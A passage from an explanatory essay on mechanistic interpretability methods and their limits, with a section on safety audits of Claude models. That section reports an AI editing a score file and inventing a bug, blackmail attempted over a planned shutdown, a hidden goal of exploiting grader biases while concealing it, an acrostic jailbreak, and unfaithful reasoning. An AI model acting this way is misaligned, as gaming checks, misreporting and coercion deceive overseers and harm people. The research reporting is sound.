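Some of the agreement also results from how the experiments were set up. The researchers kept the attention fractions frozen, so suppressing feature A removes a fixed amount from the input of feature B, and they defined the edge from A to B as that amount. They point out that such experiments almost have to confirm direct edges. The real test is whether the change in B then affects a third feature C, and finally the answer, as the graph implies.

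In the other check, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change inside the local replacement model and the original network, then compared how later layers responded. One layer after the change, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means their directions are unrelated. In a more detailed breakdown for the 18-layer model, the similarity was between 0.6 and 0.8.

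A similarity of 0.8 is less impressive than it sounds. Even if the replacement model's response has the best possible size for its direction, 1 − 0.8² = 36% of the squared size of the real response is left unexplained. The measured error was about 40%.

The discrepancies then compound from layer to layer. The direction of the response drifts gradually, but its size can become badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because the local replacement model freezes the rescaling between layers, which would normally adjust to the change. Larger transcoders did slightly worse on this check, even though they copy the normal activations more accurately.

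These results seem to conflict with the many interventions that worked as expected. The difference may be partly due to those interventions being much coarser. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features, often set them to negative values instead of zero, and reported results for the range of layers that gave the largest effect. One group in the acronym graph had only a minor effect until they set it to minus five times its normal value. Such experiments can confirm the outline of an account, for example that the last digit and the size of the sum take separate routes, without confirming most of the edges in the graph.

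### Errors and inactive features

An attribution graph can also be accurate in what it shows but miss the important part, because nobody can trace back from an error node. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a request to write a macro that searches files for passwords, disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals. The model refused, but almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to the words that caused it.

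Transcoders probably do badly here because the text looks so unlike their training data. This is unfortunate for safety researchers, who often want to explain how a model responded to something strange.

The graph also leaves out inactive features, even when their inactivity helps explain the model's answer. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for "can't answer", and features for familiar names suppress them. The model answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because the "can't answer" features are off.

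Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin, and looking at features active on at least one of the two. This works if a suitable comparison is already known. Otherwise there are tens of millions of inactive features to consider. The researchers suggest looking for features that become active after a single ablation, which would at least shorten the list.

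### When other parts take over

In the example with *p* and *q*, the spare unit is active all along. Networks can also compensate less obviously, through self-repair, in which one part changes what it does because a researcher has removed another. The circuit for indirect object identification has heads that do this, called backup name movers. When Wang and colleagues switched off the three main name movers, the backups took over, and the difference between the two names' logits fell by only about 5%. Someone relying on the test for necessity would have concluded that the main name movers hardly mattered.

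Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual heads in several model families and found self-repair on ordinary text too. The repair was imperfect and varied a great deal between prompts, and on some prompts it overcorrected.

They traced part of the effect to the final rescaling of the residual stream. For example, if removing a head shrinks the stream from size 10 to size 8, the rescaling makes everything that remains 25% stronger. Any other parts that raise the same answer's score then raise it more, even though they aren't responding to the missing head. Another part came from small sets of neurons that normally lower the answer's score and lower it less once the head is gone.

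Researchers can prevent self-repair by freezing the other parts at their normal values. This measures one connection more cleanly, but in a network that no longer responds normally. Leaving the other parts free shows what the network does without the head, but not what the head was doing before. Ameisen and colleagues consider it too strict to require that a mechanism be necessary for an answer, because several mechanisms often contribute to the same answer in parallel and none of them is indispensable.

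### Does the circuit belong to the task?

Most studies of circuits test only the task the researchers had in mind. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, checked what happens to other tasks. They used five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, each with 2 to 4 billion weights, and six tasks: two-digit addition, logical expressions, indirect object identification, finding an object's colour in a passage, easy science questions, and hard science questions.

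For each of 1,000 examples of a task, the researchers ranked the model's parts with a gradient method and kept the top 10%. The task's circuit consisted of every part that ranked in the top 10% for at least half of the examples. They then set the circuit to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples of its own task and of the others. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLPs as the parts and once with individual MLP neurons, and tried two ways of ranking.

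| Parts | Ranking method | Share of one example's parts that are in the task's circuit (median) | Extra accuracy lost when the circuit is the task's own |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heads and MLPs | Integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLPs | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | Integrated gradients | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of attention heads and MLPs were consistent across examples but barely specific to their task. Removing another task's circuit hurt performance on a task about as much as removing that task's own circuit. Circuits made of neurons were much more specific, but few neurons recurred from one example to the next. Replacing activations with averages instead of zeros led to the same conclusions.

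I think the result for heads and MLPs is partly due to how few MLPs there are. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads and only 26 MLPs, so a circuit with 10% of the model's parts has about 24 parts. With integrated gradients, over 90% of the parts in the Gemma circuits were MLPs, so the circuit for almost any task included most of the model's MLPs. This helps explain why other tasks need them too. Li and Subramani suggest that shared parts may do general work such as storing knowledge, which would make them like *r* in the toy example.

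But switching off parts that weren't shared also harmed other tasks. When the researchers switched off only the parts of addition's circuit that weren't in another task's circuit, addition lost 95% of its accuracy and the other tasks lost 25% on average. For the other five tasks, switching off the equivalent parts hurt other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more.

Indirect object identification shows how the tests can conflict. In Gemma 2 2B, Li and Subramani found 256 sparse autoencoder features that many examples shared. Switching off all of them left accuracy at 100%, but switching off each example's own top features cut the probability of the correct name by a factor of at least 160,000. They conclude that the shared features represent the wording of the prompts, while the features that identify the name differ from prompt to prompt.

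The choice of ranking method also mattered a great deal, often more than the choice of task. For the same task, the two methods' circuits shared only 23% of their combined heads and MLPs, while the circuits for two different tasks shared 56% when integrated gradients chose both.

These results come from fairly small models and tasks with short answers, but they fit other evidence that a task may not have a single circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits found on different variants of one task can share few edges and explain each other's examples poorly. Its method groups examples that the model seems to process similarly, then looks for a circuit in each group.

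### A test on a microprocessor

These methods would be easier to judge on a system that people already understand. Jonas and Kording (2017) tested the methods of brain research this way in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They simulated the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip with about 3,500 transistors, while it started up the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They then analysed recordings of its activity as if the chip were a brain.

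"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" reports an experiment that removed each transistor in turn from a simulated chip running three video games. Roughly 1,560 transistors were necessary for all three games, and about as many made no difference. Some of the rest stopped only one game when removed. Each of these helps carry out a basic operation, such as adding two binary digits, that one game happens to depend on during startup and the others don't. A researcher who didn't know how the chip works might mistake the ones that stopped only Donkey Kong for "Donkey Kong transistors", dedicated to that game.

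Other methods were misleading in similar ways. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although nobody designed them to represent brightness. Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods found interesting patterns in the data but didn't reveal how the chip processes information.

The transistor-removal experiment applies quite directly to circuits in neural networks, because it tested whether a part was necessary for one task and not for others. Its measurements were all correct, but the results were misleading because three games were too few to show what the transistors were for. Six language tasks might also be too few to show what a circuit is for.

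Jonas and Kording's microprocessor study is less of a problem for methods that trace connections. They mostly correlated recordings or removed single parts, whereas researchers can change the intermediate steps in an attribution graph and check the result. Removing single parts may also reveal even less about a language model than about the chip, because a language model usually works without any one neuron, while the chip needs many of its individual transistors.

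Researchers can run the same kind of test on transformers with Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and others published in 2023. It turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers can compare a traced circuit with the program. A method that fails this test has a serious problem, but passing is weaker evidence that the method works, because compiled weights are much tidier than trained ones.

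### Several accounts of one network

When an account passes every test, a different account may pass them too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such alternatives in networks small enough to search completely. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They tried every possible circuit in this network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, but a neuron often fit more than one gate. For instance, a neuron that adds two inputs of 0 or 1 has an activation of 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR gate if the threshold for "on" is 0.5, and an AND gate if the threshold is 1.5. The rest of the circuit rules out some of these interpretations, but an average of about 536 complete interpretations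 per circuit remained, for a total of 45,543.

Interventions didn't show which account was true either. Méloux and colleagues took two different algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network where changing an activation always had the effect that each algorithm implied. Both algorithms fit perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match them to the network.

These numbers are higher than the number of really different accounts, because two circuits count separately even if they differ by a single edge. XOR also has only four possible inputs (apart from some added noise), so there is little behaviour to test an account against. Networks that had to compute several functions at once allowed fewer interpretations, which gives some hope for language models.

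But when the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Nobody can search a language model for every valid circuit, so nobody knows how bad the problem is there.

Whether it matters that two different accounts fit the same network depends on why someone wants an account. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, that describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions, and having both causes no trouble. Likewise, if two accounts of a network agree about every input and intervention that people care about, either will do for prediction. The danger is that a researcher finds one account, sees it pass the usual tests,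 and assumes it will also be right about untested cases.

Méloux and colleagues found that picking the smallest circuit doesn't reliably single out one explanation, and they question whether one extra node is a good reason to reject a different account. They see more promise in requiring an account to cover the whole network, including why the parts outside the circuit don't matter.

### Turning an account into a proof

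Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, require an account of a network to support a proof that the network's accuracy is at least some number. The proof has to assume the worst case for anything the account doesn't explain.

Researchers trained 151 tiny transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Their average accuracy was 99.92%. The head attends more strongly to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and copies what it attends to.

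Anyone can establish the model's accuracy without understanding how it works, by running it on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. Gross and colleagues used their understanding to check fewer cases. The head's output is a weighted average of what it copies from each number. So if the model outputs the largest number when each of the others is present separately, it also does so when they are mixed. For the input 60, 12, 35, 7, they only need to check inputs that contain 60, the final 7 and at most one other number from the list, such as 60, 12, 12, 7 and 60, 35, 35, 7. That leaves roughly 64³ combinations.

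An even shorter proof uses the fact that attention depends mainly on a number's size. Numbers well below the largest get little attention, so the proof can group them and assume that the head copies whichever one would do the most harm.

| Proof | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check at most three different numbers at a time | 34 million | 95.31% |
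| Also treat small numbers as a group | 2 million | 70.2% |

Understanding the model made the proof about 4 million times shorter and lowered the accuracy it guaranteed by less than five percentage points. Making the proof another 16 times shorter lowered the guaranteed accuracy by 25 points. The models themselves were still as accurate as before, so the gap of nearly 30 points between 70.2% and 99.92% reflects what the shortest proof in the table failed to capture.

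An advantage of this test is that a wrong account can only produce a weak guarantee, not a false one. More faithful accounts also gave better guarantees. Among proofs of the same type, figures were higher for models whose attention came closer to depending on size alone.

The method can greatly overestimate the combined effect of small errors that have no pattern. Suppose a network contains 1,000 unexplained numbers, each of which adds or subtracts 1 at random. Their sum will usually be within about 60 of zero. But without information about the signs, a proof must allow for a sum of 1,000 and carry that allowance into the next layer. In the tiny transformers, attention depends on four matrices multiplied together. Gross and colleagues could approximate the product well, but when they approximated each matrix separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combined, the possible error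 was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, which made the guarantee worthless.

This happened in a single-layer model. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel out in practice. They suggest replacing worst-case proofs with arguments about what typically happens, which would be easier to scale but would no longer guarantee anything. A proof also needs a precise definition of success, which exists for a task like outputting the largest number but not for giving honest advice.

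*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a general way to grade explanations because they reward both accuracy and simplicity. It lists two later studies that use them, including *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (Wu, Jaburi and others, 2024), which covers one-hidden-layer networks that learned to combine elements of a mathematical group. Its proofs guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Wu and colleagues also tried to build proofs from earlier explanations of the same kind of network but got no useful guarantee, so those explanations had left out something important. There doesn't appear to be a compact proof for any language model trained on ordinary text.

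### Can people predict more with a trace?

All of these tests compare an account with a network, but none measures whether a person who reads the account can predict what the network will do next. Following the network in the most demanding sense requires that ability. No published controlled study appears to have had people use circuits or attribution graphs to predict a network's behaviour on new inputs.

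The closest evidence of how well people can make predictions from a traced account is a handful of successful predictions by researchers. For example, Gao and colleagues made a correct prediction about long nested lists, which is good evidence for their bracket circuit. But they are experts, and nobody counted how often such predictions fail. ADAG's scores don't show how well a person would do, because a language model made the predictions.

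Controlled studies of older kinds of explanation give reason for caution. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, asked people to predict a classifier's outputs before and after they saw explanations of its behaviour. They tested five methods on text and tabular data, and found clear evidence of a benefit in only two cases. People's ratings of the explanations also didn't predict how much they helped. If the same is true of attribution graphs, a researcher who finds a graph satisfying has little evidence that it is useful.

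A similar study for attribution graphs would be fairly easy to run. One group could study the graphs for a set of prompts while another spent the same time looking only at the prompts and the model's answers. Both would then predict the answers to new prompts, including some where a researcher had suppressed a feature. The comparison group is essential because people can often guess a language model's output without knowing how it works internally. For example, someone who predicts that it will answer "Sacramento" when the prompt mentions Oakland may be relying only on knowing the capital of California.

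## What has been traced so far, from toy networks to deployed models

Researchers have come close to fully understanding only very small networks. In the models that people use, researchers have explained parts of individual answers and collected a growing number of clues about what the network is doing, such as good evidence that it is currently representing a spider.

### Networks small enough to explain

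In 2023, Nanda and colleagues worked out how a one-layer transformer does addition modulo 113 (*Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*). In this kind of addition, the count starts again after 113, as on a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 gives 7.

The network turns each number into an angle. For a frequency *k*, the number *a* becomes the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113, and the network represents it by its cosine and sine. The attention heads and the MLP then combine the values for *a* and *b* into the cosine and sine of the two angles added together, using a rule from school trigonometry:

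*cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) × cos(wb) − sin(wa) × sin(wb)*

Finally, the network gives each possible answer *c* a score that is roughly a sum, over a few frequencies, of

*cos(w(a + b − c))*

Each of these cosines reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer, but a single frequency might not separate that answer from its neighbours. An answer that is off by one still scores 0.998 when *k* is 1, but scores −0.61 when *k* is 40. Adding the cosines for several frequencies therefore makes the right answer stand out.

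Nanda and colleagues could read much of this from the weights and activations. Removing the frequencies they had identified ruined the network's performance, while removing the others did not. The task has only 113² = 12,769 possible inputs, so a computer can check the account on all of them. The account still describes only particular trained networks. Later in 2023, Zhong and colleagues found that similar networks sometimes learn a different algorithm for the same sums (*The Clock and the Pizza*).

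An earlier success came in a larger network, Google's image classifier InceptionV1, which has a family of neurons that detect curves at different angles. In work published in 2020 and 2021, Cammarata and colleagues traced these neurons back to earlier ones that detect short lines. Lines that lie along the right curve excite a curve detector, and lines at the wrong angle tend to inhibit it. The researchers then used this explanation to set the weights of an artificial curve detector by hand. It behaved much like the original, so the explanation is probably a good one. But this took detailed manual work on one family of neurons, in a network that sorts photographs into a thousand classes.

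In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, recalls a similar finding, a neuron that detected cars partly from the wheels underneath. He and his colleagues later found few neurons this easy to interpret in language models.

### Case studies in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The attribution graphs that Lindsey and colleagues published in March 2025 were a large step up because they came from a model that Anthropic was selling. They showed only successes, chosen from the roughly one quarter of prompts that gave satisfying insight, and even these captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. A trained reader could sometimes spot the key steps in under ten minutes, but reading and testing the whole graph took longer.

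In the account of the Dallas prompt, the network processes the state and the request for a capital separately, then combines them at the end. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left the "say a capital" features largely unchanged, and the model named other states' capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" but not "Texas". The researchers could also replace Texas with places that aren't US states, although some of these swaps took a stronger intervention. The researchers suggest that such places may fit less naturally into the mechanism.

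The next case study tests whether a model that writes one token at a time can plan ahead. Given a first line of verse ending in "grab it", Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. This suggests that it did not improvise until the last word and only then look for a rhyme.

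Lindsey and colleagues tested this by changing the planned word. Steering the model at the line break changed the word at the end of the next line, while the same steering at other positions had no effect. Suppressing "rabbit" also changed the words leading up to the rhyme, so that the line led naturally to "habit" instead. In 25 randomly chosen poems, they injected features for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time.

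But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the transcoder may have missed the plan, or the model may not have made one.

Another case study looks at how Haiku determines whether it can answer a question. Its "can't answer" features appear to be on by default in conversations with a user, and a familiar name such as Michael Jordan turns them off through a set of "known answer" features. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin, an invented person, plays and switched on the "known answer" features, the model named an apparently random sport. When they switched those features off in the Jordan prompt, the model sometimes expressed uncertainty.

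This mechanism helped explain a mistake that the researchers hadn't induced. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one that he didn't write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised his name even though it didn't know what he had written. Strongly suppressing these features made it decline to answer.

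Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Michael Jordan. Interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity to produce interesting effects. Lindsey and colleagues take this as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism.

They had more success showing that the model reuses its parts. They asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and 20 of the 27 features in the language-independent part of the account were active in all three languages. Features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt made the model give a synonym in whichever language it was using. Replacing the features for "small" with features for "hot" also worked across languages. An account of one prompt can therefore reveal a mechanism that handles others, although these swaps also needed unnaturally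 strong interventions.

Most of what Haiku does is still unexplained. Anthropic wrote in its summary of this research, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, that developers "don't understand how models do most of the things they do".

### Reading words from the middle of a model

Some of the same researchers later tried a quicker approach on larger models. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) asked which words an activation tends to make a model say, immediately or later. They mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, repeated key results on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and ran some analyses on Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026.

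Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, works like this:

1. For one layer and one token position, a program computes how a small change in the residual stream would change the final layer's stream at that position and at every later one. The resulting table of gradients is called a Jacobian.
2. The program averages these tables over many positions in 1,000 prompts, which gives one matrix for each layer, *J_ℓ*.
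3. To read an activation *h* on a new prompt, it multiplies *h* by this matrix and then by the weights that normally turn the final stream into logits.

In symbols,

*lens(h) = softmax(W_U × norm(J_ℓ × h))*

where *norm* is the usual rescaling. The result is a ranked list of words. An older tool, the logit lens, leaves out *J_ℓ* and so assumes that every layer represents words in the same way. It agrees closely with the J-lens in the last few layers but is less reliable earlier on.

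Like backpropagation, the J-lens adds up all the paths from a middle layer to the output without listing them. But the sum doesn't show which paths mattered, and because *J_ℓ* is an average over many prompts, it doesn't describe the paths that were active on a particular prompt.

The lens can nevertheless reveal steps that never appear in the text. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it shows "spider" in the middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with a hidden step like this, such swaps produced the intended answer 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

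The swap might have worked only because the direction for "spider" also contains some of the direction for "8". To check, the researchers swapped either the hidden step (the animal) or the answer (the number) at different depths and compared the effects. Swapping the animal took effect earlier, by about 17% of the model's depth, as expected if the model works out the animal before the number. On the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the lens's list in successively later layers of Opus 4.5.

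They also tested whether the lens picks out a special part of the model's representation. They found directions for concepts without using the lens, then split each into a part made from a few lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only about 6–7% of the variance in one experiment, where the model named something it had thought of, and 10–15% in the other, where it answered a two-step question.

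| What the researchers swapped | Named the substitute (among top five outputs) | Gave the matching answer to a two-step question (top output) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The lens direction itself | 88% | 60% |
| The lens part of a separately found direction | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the relevant lens directions held at normal values | 0% | 6% |

So a small part of each representation had most of the effect. The last row suggests that even the rest of the representation had its effect mainly by changing what the lens could read in later layers.

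A single swap can also affect many different computations. When the researchers replaced "France" with "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent when prompted for each. But across 16 kinds of question, this worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The model may handle small numbers elsewhere, or the lens may have the wrong directions for them.

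### Does the lens trace computation?

The lens alone can show that the model represents "spider", but not how the model derived it from "spins webs" or which heads and neurons turned "spider" into 8. The swaps add causal evidence about one intermediate step. An attribution graph is meant to show the connections between steps.

Two of the experiments show how the list of words alone could mislead a reader. In one, Sonnet 4.5 read passages in Spanish and other languages. For the Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whether the model had to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, or simply continue the text. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the answers to the first two tasks, and the author became Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, so the word made no difference to that task.

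The other experiment shows the opposite problem. When the model continued a passage whose lines had a fixed width, it broke its own lines in about the right place, so it must have kept track of their length. But numbers appeared in the lens only when the researchers asked how long a line was, or asked a question that depended on its length. A swap test can show that a visible word is irrelevant, but it can't find information that the lens doesn't show.

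A lot of information falls into this second category. In the layers where the lens works best, about 25 lens directions are active at a time, and they explain less than 10% of the variance in the activations. The lens is mostly unreadable in the first third of the model, and its basic version covers only concepts with single-token names.

To test what the model could do without this content, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest lens directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to say. In the strongest version, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but the model could still classify the sentiment of a text, find answers in a passage and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Reading everything in the lens would therefore reveal much of the model's flexible reasoning but little of its routine processing.

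The researchers did find some of the mechanism that moves this content. About 1% of the attention heads in the relevant layers seem to specialise in copying lens directions between positions. In one experiment, they inserted a concept into the model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed anything. Switching off those heads cut the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%, while switching off random heads had no such effect. This is closer to tracing, but it describes how the model moves a whole class of content, not how it reaches a particular answer.

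The paper compares this content to a "global workspace", a neuroscientific theory in which information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), neuroscientists who work on that theory, respond in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* They exchanged several rounds of comments with one of the paper's authors before publication, and say that the paper changed partly because of their queries. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences. *J-Space*, an outside explainer that tries to reproduce a small example on an open model, concludes that the results don't settle that question.

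### Clues in safety audits

The system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which reports how Anthropic tested the model, describes a case in which the model received fake search results claiming that the company had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored them and instead told the user about invented progress in interpretability. Someone reading only the conversation couldn't tell whether the model had misread the results or distrusted them. When Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to the fake results, it showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", so the model had probably recognised an attempt to manipulate it.

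They also used the lens on transcripts from Anthropic's audit of Opus 4.6 before its release. In one, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance but instead edited the file containing the score. The lens showed "manipulation" as it typed the false figures. In another, the model failed to find a bug and decided to invent one, and the lens showed "panic" and then "fake". These words make an innocent explanation less likely. But the transcripts already showed the behavior, so the examples don't show how often the lens would reveal a problem that nobody had noticed.

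An experiment on Sonnet 4.5 provides stronger evidence. In a fictional scenario, the model learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. The lens showed "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". After Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for words that marked the scenario as artificial, the share of runs in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and the number in which it attempted blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. So the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising the test.

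Researchers have used both tracing and the lens to find signs of a hidden goal in a model deliberately trained to have one. The model had learned to exploit the supposed biases of the automated graders used in training, and to conceal this. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for these biases that was active in all 100 short dialogues, but in only one of the same 100 messages without the dialogue format. One supposed bias favoured poems that ended with a verse about the poem itself. Suppressing the related features lowered the probability of such a verse from about 48% to 12%.

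The lens showed "reward" and "bias" at the start of the same model's answers, even to questions such as "What is 17 times 23?" It showed neither word in a comparison model without the hidden goal. Finding these words took far less work than building a graph, but both teams already knew the goal. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method could easily miss a dangerous computation, so finding nothing is only very modest evidence that a model is safe.

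### Long tasks and written reasoning

A long task involves thousands of forward passes. Each can use activations from earlier positions, text the model has written, and any tool results. A complete trace would have to connect all these passes. An early decision might affect the outcome only after the model has written it down and read it back.

Even a short answer can involve this kind of loop. Lindsey and colleagues studied a prompt that hid the word "bomb" in the first letters of four words and asked Haiku how to make one. The graph shows that the model extracted the letters separately and that each contributed to the output. The model never combined them internally, so it seems to have had no representation of the whole word until it had written it. It then began to comply and didn't refuse until the start of the next sentence.

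Explaining this took graphs for several tokens and a series of experiments. Strengthening a "make a bomb" feature just after the model had written the word could make the model refuse immediately, which suggests that it hadn't yet connected the word with the request. The researchers also found that starting a new sentence gave the model a chance to refuse, but an important part of that mechanism worked through attention, so it didn't appear in the graphs.

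A model's written reasoning provides a trace that takes much less effort to obtain. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and anyone can read them. These steps can also help the model reach its answer. When Gurnee and colleagues removed lens content from Sonnet 4.5, its performance on school maths problems held up much better if it could write out its working. They think the written steps stored what the model would otherwise have had to hold in its activations.

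But a model's written working can influence its answer without describing how the model produced it. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku a problem that required multiplying the cosine of 23,423, which it can't readily compute, by 5, and told it that someone had already got a final answer of 4. The graph shows that the model worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8, and then presented 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers suggested other answers, it reached those as well. On an easier problem that involved the square root of 0.64, it calculated the right value whatever the hint said.

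Someone who read only the two explanations could not have told which was genuine. Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 was also wrong, because it described carrying the one, which Haiku had not done.

A program might be able to flag explanations like these for people to check. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, say that tracing every token of a long explanation takes too much computation and gives more detail than anyone can use. For each sentence, their method takes the tokens the model was most uncertain about and replaces each one to measure how much the rest of the sentence and the model's next predictions change. It then builds a small circuit around the few tokens that matter most.

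A trained network then compresses each circuit into a list of numbers. The method links the sentences into two graphs, one based on the circuits and the other on the model's average activations during each sentence. It treats a larger difference between the graphs as stronger evidence that the explanation is unfaithful. Shen and colleagues report that it outperformed earlier detectors on four datasets.

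This makes tracing more practical for long texts, but it produces a score, not an explanation a person can follow. Both graphs come from the model's activations, so the score doesn't directly compare the computation with what the sentences mean. The correct labels in the datasets are based on visible signs of unfaithfulness, so the results don't show how well the method detects unfaithful explanations that look sound.

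Written reasoning may also become less useful to people who monitor models. OpenAI said in September 2026 that monitorability was declining.

### How much should researchers aim for?

Amodei wants interpretability to become something like an MRI scan for AI, able to find a wide range of problems, including deception and power-seeking. In April 2025 he said he would bet strongly on this happening within five to ten years. He also set Anthropic the goal that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He is in a hurry because AI systems might become extremely powerful before anyone can inspect them properly.

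He acknowledged that researchers had far to go. They had found over 30 million features in a medium-sized model, but he thought even a small one might contain a billion or more concepts, in which case 30 million would be at most 3%. They had also traced only a small number of what he expected to be millions of circuits.

Hendrycks and Hiscott responded to this kind of ambition in May 2025 with *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argue that large networks are complex systems, like organisms or the weather, which rarely have a mechanistic explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They recommend working from the top down instead, by studying how a model represents high-level concepts across many neurons.

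This objection is stronger against trying to understand a network in full detail than against Amodei's scan, since a doctor can find a tumour without explaining every cell in the body. The J-lens also fits Hendrycks and Hiscott's advice fairly well, because researchers use it to look for readable representations and test their effects without first identifying the circuits that produce them. Their argument doesn't settle whether such methods can become reliable enough for Amodei's purposes.

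At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* why it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. Nanda, who had worked out the modular addition network, co-wrote the piece. The team would instead choose problems that matter for AI safety, measure progress on concrete tasks, and try simple methods before complicated ones. If reading a model's written reasoning or training a small classifier on its activations solves a problem, tracing a circuit may add nothing.

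Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on sparse transformers, defended the older goal that December in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argued that researchers are making measurable progress towards small, faithful circuits, and that understanding why a system works is more likely to help when circumstances change than a method that has only worked so far. This matters for safety because a clue that is reliable in ordinary cases may fail in unusual ones, and a model that deceives people may well be one of those.

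Incomplete circuits have the same weakness, though. The graph for a disguised request can consist mostly of errors, just when someone needs it. Ambitious methods have a clearer advantage earlier, when nobody knows what to look for. Lindsey and colleagues accept that a simple classifier may work for testing an idea once somebody has it, but they expect coming up with the idea will often be the hardest part. Several of their graphs showed mechanisms they say they wouldn't have guessed.

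In 2026, Gurnee and colleagues made a correct and fairly surprising prediction about a model without tracing most of its circuits. They reasoned that if a model thinks using representations of things it might say, then teaching it what to say when interrupted should also change how it thinks during uninterrupted tasks. They trained Haiku 4.5 to explain relevant ethical principles whenever someone paused a task and asked it to reflect, and its behaviour also improved on tasks without any interruption. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" now appeared in the lens during those tasks, and removing the directions for those words undid most of the improvement.

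To check whether Amodei's goal of detecting most problems by 2027 has been met, someone would have to hide many different problems in models, give the models to investigators who don't know what to look for, and count how many problems they miss. He describes an early exercise of this sort in which several teams, some with the help of interpretability tools, found a flaw that another team had deliberately introduced. One flaw isn't enough to estimate how often such tools fail.
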